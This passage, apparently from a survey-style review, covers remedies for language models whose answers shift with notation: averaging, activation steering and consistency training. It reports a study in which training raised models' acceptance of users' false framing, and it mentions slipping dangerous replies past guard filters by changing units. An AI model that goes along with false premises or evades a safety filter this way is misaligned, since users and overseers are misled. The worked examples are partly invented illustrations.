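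Longer answers cost more. For currencies, the paper's table lists an additional cost of 302%, which would make an explained answer about four times as expensive as a direct one, but one passage describes a rise *to* 300%, which would make it three times as expensive. For weights and distances, the additional cost was about 200%. Someone who asks for GDP in dollars can get a good answer without the explanation, so the extra cost falls on people who use other currencies, many of them in poorer countries.

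In 91% of the explanations about currencies, the models started from US dollars. In effect, they were putting the question into a standard form themselves, which might reduce judgment shifts as well as reading errors. This is a guess, because Bui and colleagues tested only facts. One reason to doubt it is that even models that reason before answering often gave different advice depending on whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses.

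### Averaging over notations

Another option is to ask the question in every notation and average the answers. Let G be a set of n changes of notation, including no change at all. The set must be *closed*, which means that any two changes in a row amount to another change in the set, and that every change has a reverse in the set. Define the averaged answer F, and apply it to a restated question h·x:

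F(x) = (1/n) · Σ f(g·x), summed over every g in G

F(h·x) = (1/n) · Σ f(g·h·x) = F(x)

The last step works because, as g runs through the whole set, "h and then g" also runs through the whole set, in a different order. The sum has the same terms, so the average is invariant.

For example, suppose a model rates the risk of drinking some water from 1 to 10. It gives 6 when the arsenic level is written as 12 µg/L, 4 when it is written as 0.012 mg/L and 8 when it is written as 12,000 ng/L. The average is 6. A user who starts with milligrams gets the same three scores in a different order, so the average is still 6.

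The guarantee fails if the set isn't closed. Suppose the system averages only the answers to the user's own version and the mg/L version. A user who writes in µg/L gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5, one who writes in ng/L gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6, and one who writes in mg/L gets 4.

Paleka and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their *ArbitrageForecaster*, a system that corrects a model's forecasts. It writes a related question, gets a forecast for both questions, and moves the two forecasts to the nearest values that would give a trader no guaranteed profit. If a question gets 50% and its paraphrase gets 60%, the corrected forecast is about 55%. But when a user asks the paraphrase, the system pairs it with a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If that second paraphrase gets 70%, the user receives about 65%, and the two corrected forecasts are as far apart as the originals were. The difficulty arises because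 there is always another paraphrase to write, and a fixed list of three units avoids it.

Applying the correction repeatedly made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent, but only on the rules that the system corrected for. There was no reliable gain on other rules or in accuracy. Each round also doubles the number of forecasts for rules that involve two questions, so four rounds take 16.

The system has to convert answers that are quantities to one unit before combining them. A median is safer than a mean. If three versions of the carpenter's question in Atta-Duncan's test give 36.3, 36.3 and 3,630 metres, the mean is about 1,234 metres but the median is 36.3. For yes/no verdicts, the system can take a majority vote.

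Averaging a model's answers across notations gives every user the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. If the water deserves a score of 8, the average of 6 is wrong for everyone, including the user who would have got an 8 by asking in nanograms. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the notations share, and it lets a misreading in one notation affect every user's answer.

If a model's answers to the same question differ across notations, that might be a sign that they are unreliable. Atta-Duncan tested this idea with 9,000 model calls, comparing disagreement across notations with disagreement across paraphrases and giving each method the same number of calls. Disagreement across notations was no better at identifying wrong answers, and it raised many more false alarms. The test used only 120 arithmetic problems, and the models made few errors on them, so neither method had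 many errors to catch.

### Steering a model's internal activity

*Activation steering* changes the numbers a model computes as it answers, but not its stored weights. Huang and colleagues recorded these numbers under prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that discouraged it. They used the difference to find a direction associated with the bias, then subtracted that direction while the model answered new questions.

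Steering the models against judgment biases reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost none of its general ability, but some of Qwen2.5 72B's ability test scores fell by up to 19 points. None of the biases involved units or calendars. To try the method on notation, researchers would need to record the model's activity on many pairs of equivalent questions and check that steering did not also weaken its ability to judge how large a quantity is.

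### Training on restated questions

The simplest training method adds restated questions to the training data. If the data contain a question about 12 µg/L with the answer "yes", a program adds the same question with 0.012 mg/L and the same answer. If the answer is a quantity, the program has to convert that too.

*RoParQ* (2025) did this kind of training on open models with paraphrased questions instead of different notations, and included reasoning in the examples. Small models became as consistent as much larger ones that had not had this training, and sometimes more consistent.

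A more direct method penalises the model for giving different answers to a pair of equivalent questions. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes", and let y be 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 if it isn't. One possible loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

loss = average of (p − y)² + λ · average of (p(x) − p(g·x))²

The first term measures error, and the second is the *consistency penalty*. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

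Without the first term, a model could minimize the penalty by giving every question the same answer. The penalty is an average of squared differences, so it can't go below zero, and a constant answer makes every difference zero. Similarly, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes Paleka and colleagues' tests for paraphrases and for opposite events.

The error term prevents this only if λ isn't too large. Suppose the question is whether water is over the US limit for arsenic, and two models give these probabilities of "yes":

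| | 12 µg/L | 0.012 mg/L | 8 µg/L | 0.008 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A has an average error of 0.045 and a penalty of 0.02, while model B has an average error of 0.25 and no penalty. With λ = 1, model A has the lower loss, 0.065 against 0.25. When λ is above 10.25, model B has the lower loss even though it is useless. A model that always gave the right answer with certainty would beat both at any λ, but training may not produce one.

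Another protection is to add companion questions to the data, such as one about 8 mg/L alongside one about 8 µg/L, because a model that ignores the quantity gets one of them wrong.

#### Consistency training in 2025 and 2026

*Flip-Flop Consistency* trains a model to be consistent without using correct answers. The model answers several versions of a question, and if more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer c becomes the target for all V versions:

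loss = −(1/V) · Σ log p(c | version v)

A further term pulls uncertain or differing answers towards those of the confident majority. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question. An earlier method, *swarm distillation*, instead pulled the answers to every version towards the average across all versions. Other researchers had found that this made models more consistent but less accurate.

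Across 11 datasets, the new method raised agreement between versions by an average of 11.6% and F1, a measure of accuracy, by an average of 8.9%. The rise in F1 shows that the models hadn't just learned to give one constant answer. Much of the gain carried over to new material. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. It also rose for prompt formats not used in training.

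A majority vote would be riskier with notation. The method depends on wrong answers differing from one another, so that the most common answer is usually right, but they can't differ much when the only options are yes and no. Suppose a model reads a permit's expiry date correctly in the Gregorian calendar, misreads it in the Hijri, Hebrew and Persian calendars, and wrongly concludes each time that the permit has expired. The wrong verdict wins three to one, and training would teach the model to give it for the Gregorian date too.

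*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies consistency training to *guard models*, which estimate how safe a chatbot's reply is. One language model paraphrases each reply, another checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the guard model learns to give all the versions similar scores. The same approach might help stop people from getting a dangerous reply past a filter by changing its units.

*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency more generally, including across users from different backgrounds. The model would have to give the same response only when the user's background is irrelevant to the task, and could still use legitimate context. Training on currencies needs a similar exception for questions where the currency is a useful clue to the user's country.

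No published study seems to have trained a model to judge consistently across units, currencies, calendars or numerals. The training data would be easier to produce than paraphrases, because a program can generate millions of exactly equivalent pairs without needing a language model to check them. Whether the training would generalize to other notations is harder to predict. A model trained on grams and milligrams might learn to disregard the choice of unit in general, and so do better with litres. But those pairs would not teach it how long a Hijri month is, so it could still misread a Hijri deadline.

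### When consistency improves and judgment doesn't

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026) shows that training can make moral verdicts steadier without making them better. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments that won.

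The researchers then tested the model on other material. Swapping the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios before training and 6.6% after. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a problem when giving everyday advice rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The model itself classified which replies accepted the user's framing, so the 5.2% and 7.5% figures are uncertain. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rate also rose, by 4.3 percentage points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to reach a firm verdict, and that the easiest way to do so is to start from the question's premises.

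Prompting had a stronger version of the same side effect. Four carefully chosen examples, with no training, cut order-induced flips to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. On the positive side, the examples also made the model less likely to side automatically with whoever was telling the story.

On a related task, however, the model was less consistent after training. When it judged which of two arguments was better, changing their order altered its choice in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

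The training rewarded good arguments and did not directly reward consistency. The study also covers a single small model, and the order of two options isn't notation. Still, anyone who trains a model to give the same verdict in kilometres and miles should check its accuracy and whether it now accepts false premises more often.

### Reading errors or judgment shifts?

The remedies differ in which kind of failure they can fix:

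| Remedy | Reading errors | Judgment shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization | Avoids the model's own, but the rewriting program can make new ones | Removes them |
| Calendar or conversion tool | Fixes most | May leave them, because the model still sees the original notation |
| Digit list or worked examples | Reduces some | Untested |
| Writing out the conversion | Fixes most in large models | Untested |
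| Averaging over notations | Spreads them across all users | Evens them out |
| Training on restated questions | May help with notations in the training data | Untested for notation |

In the invented test of 200 water questions, the excess flip rate fell from 10 to 4.7 percentage points when the tester excluded the questions the model misread, so a perfect conversion tool might remove about half of the problem. Canonicalization would remove the rest too, because the model would receive every user's reading in µg/L.
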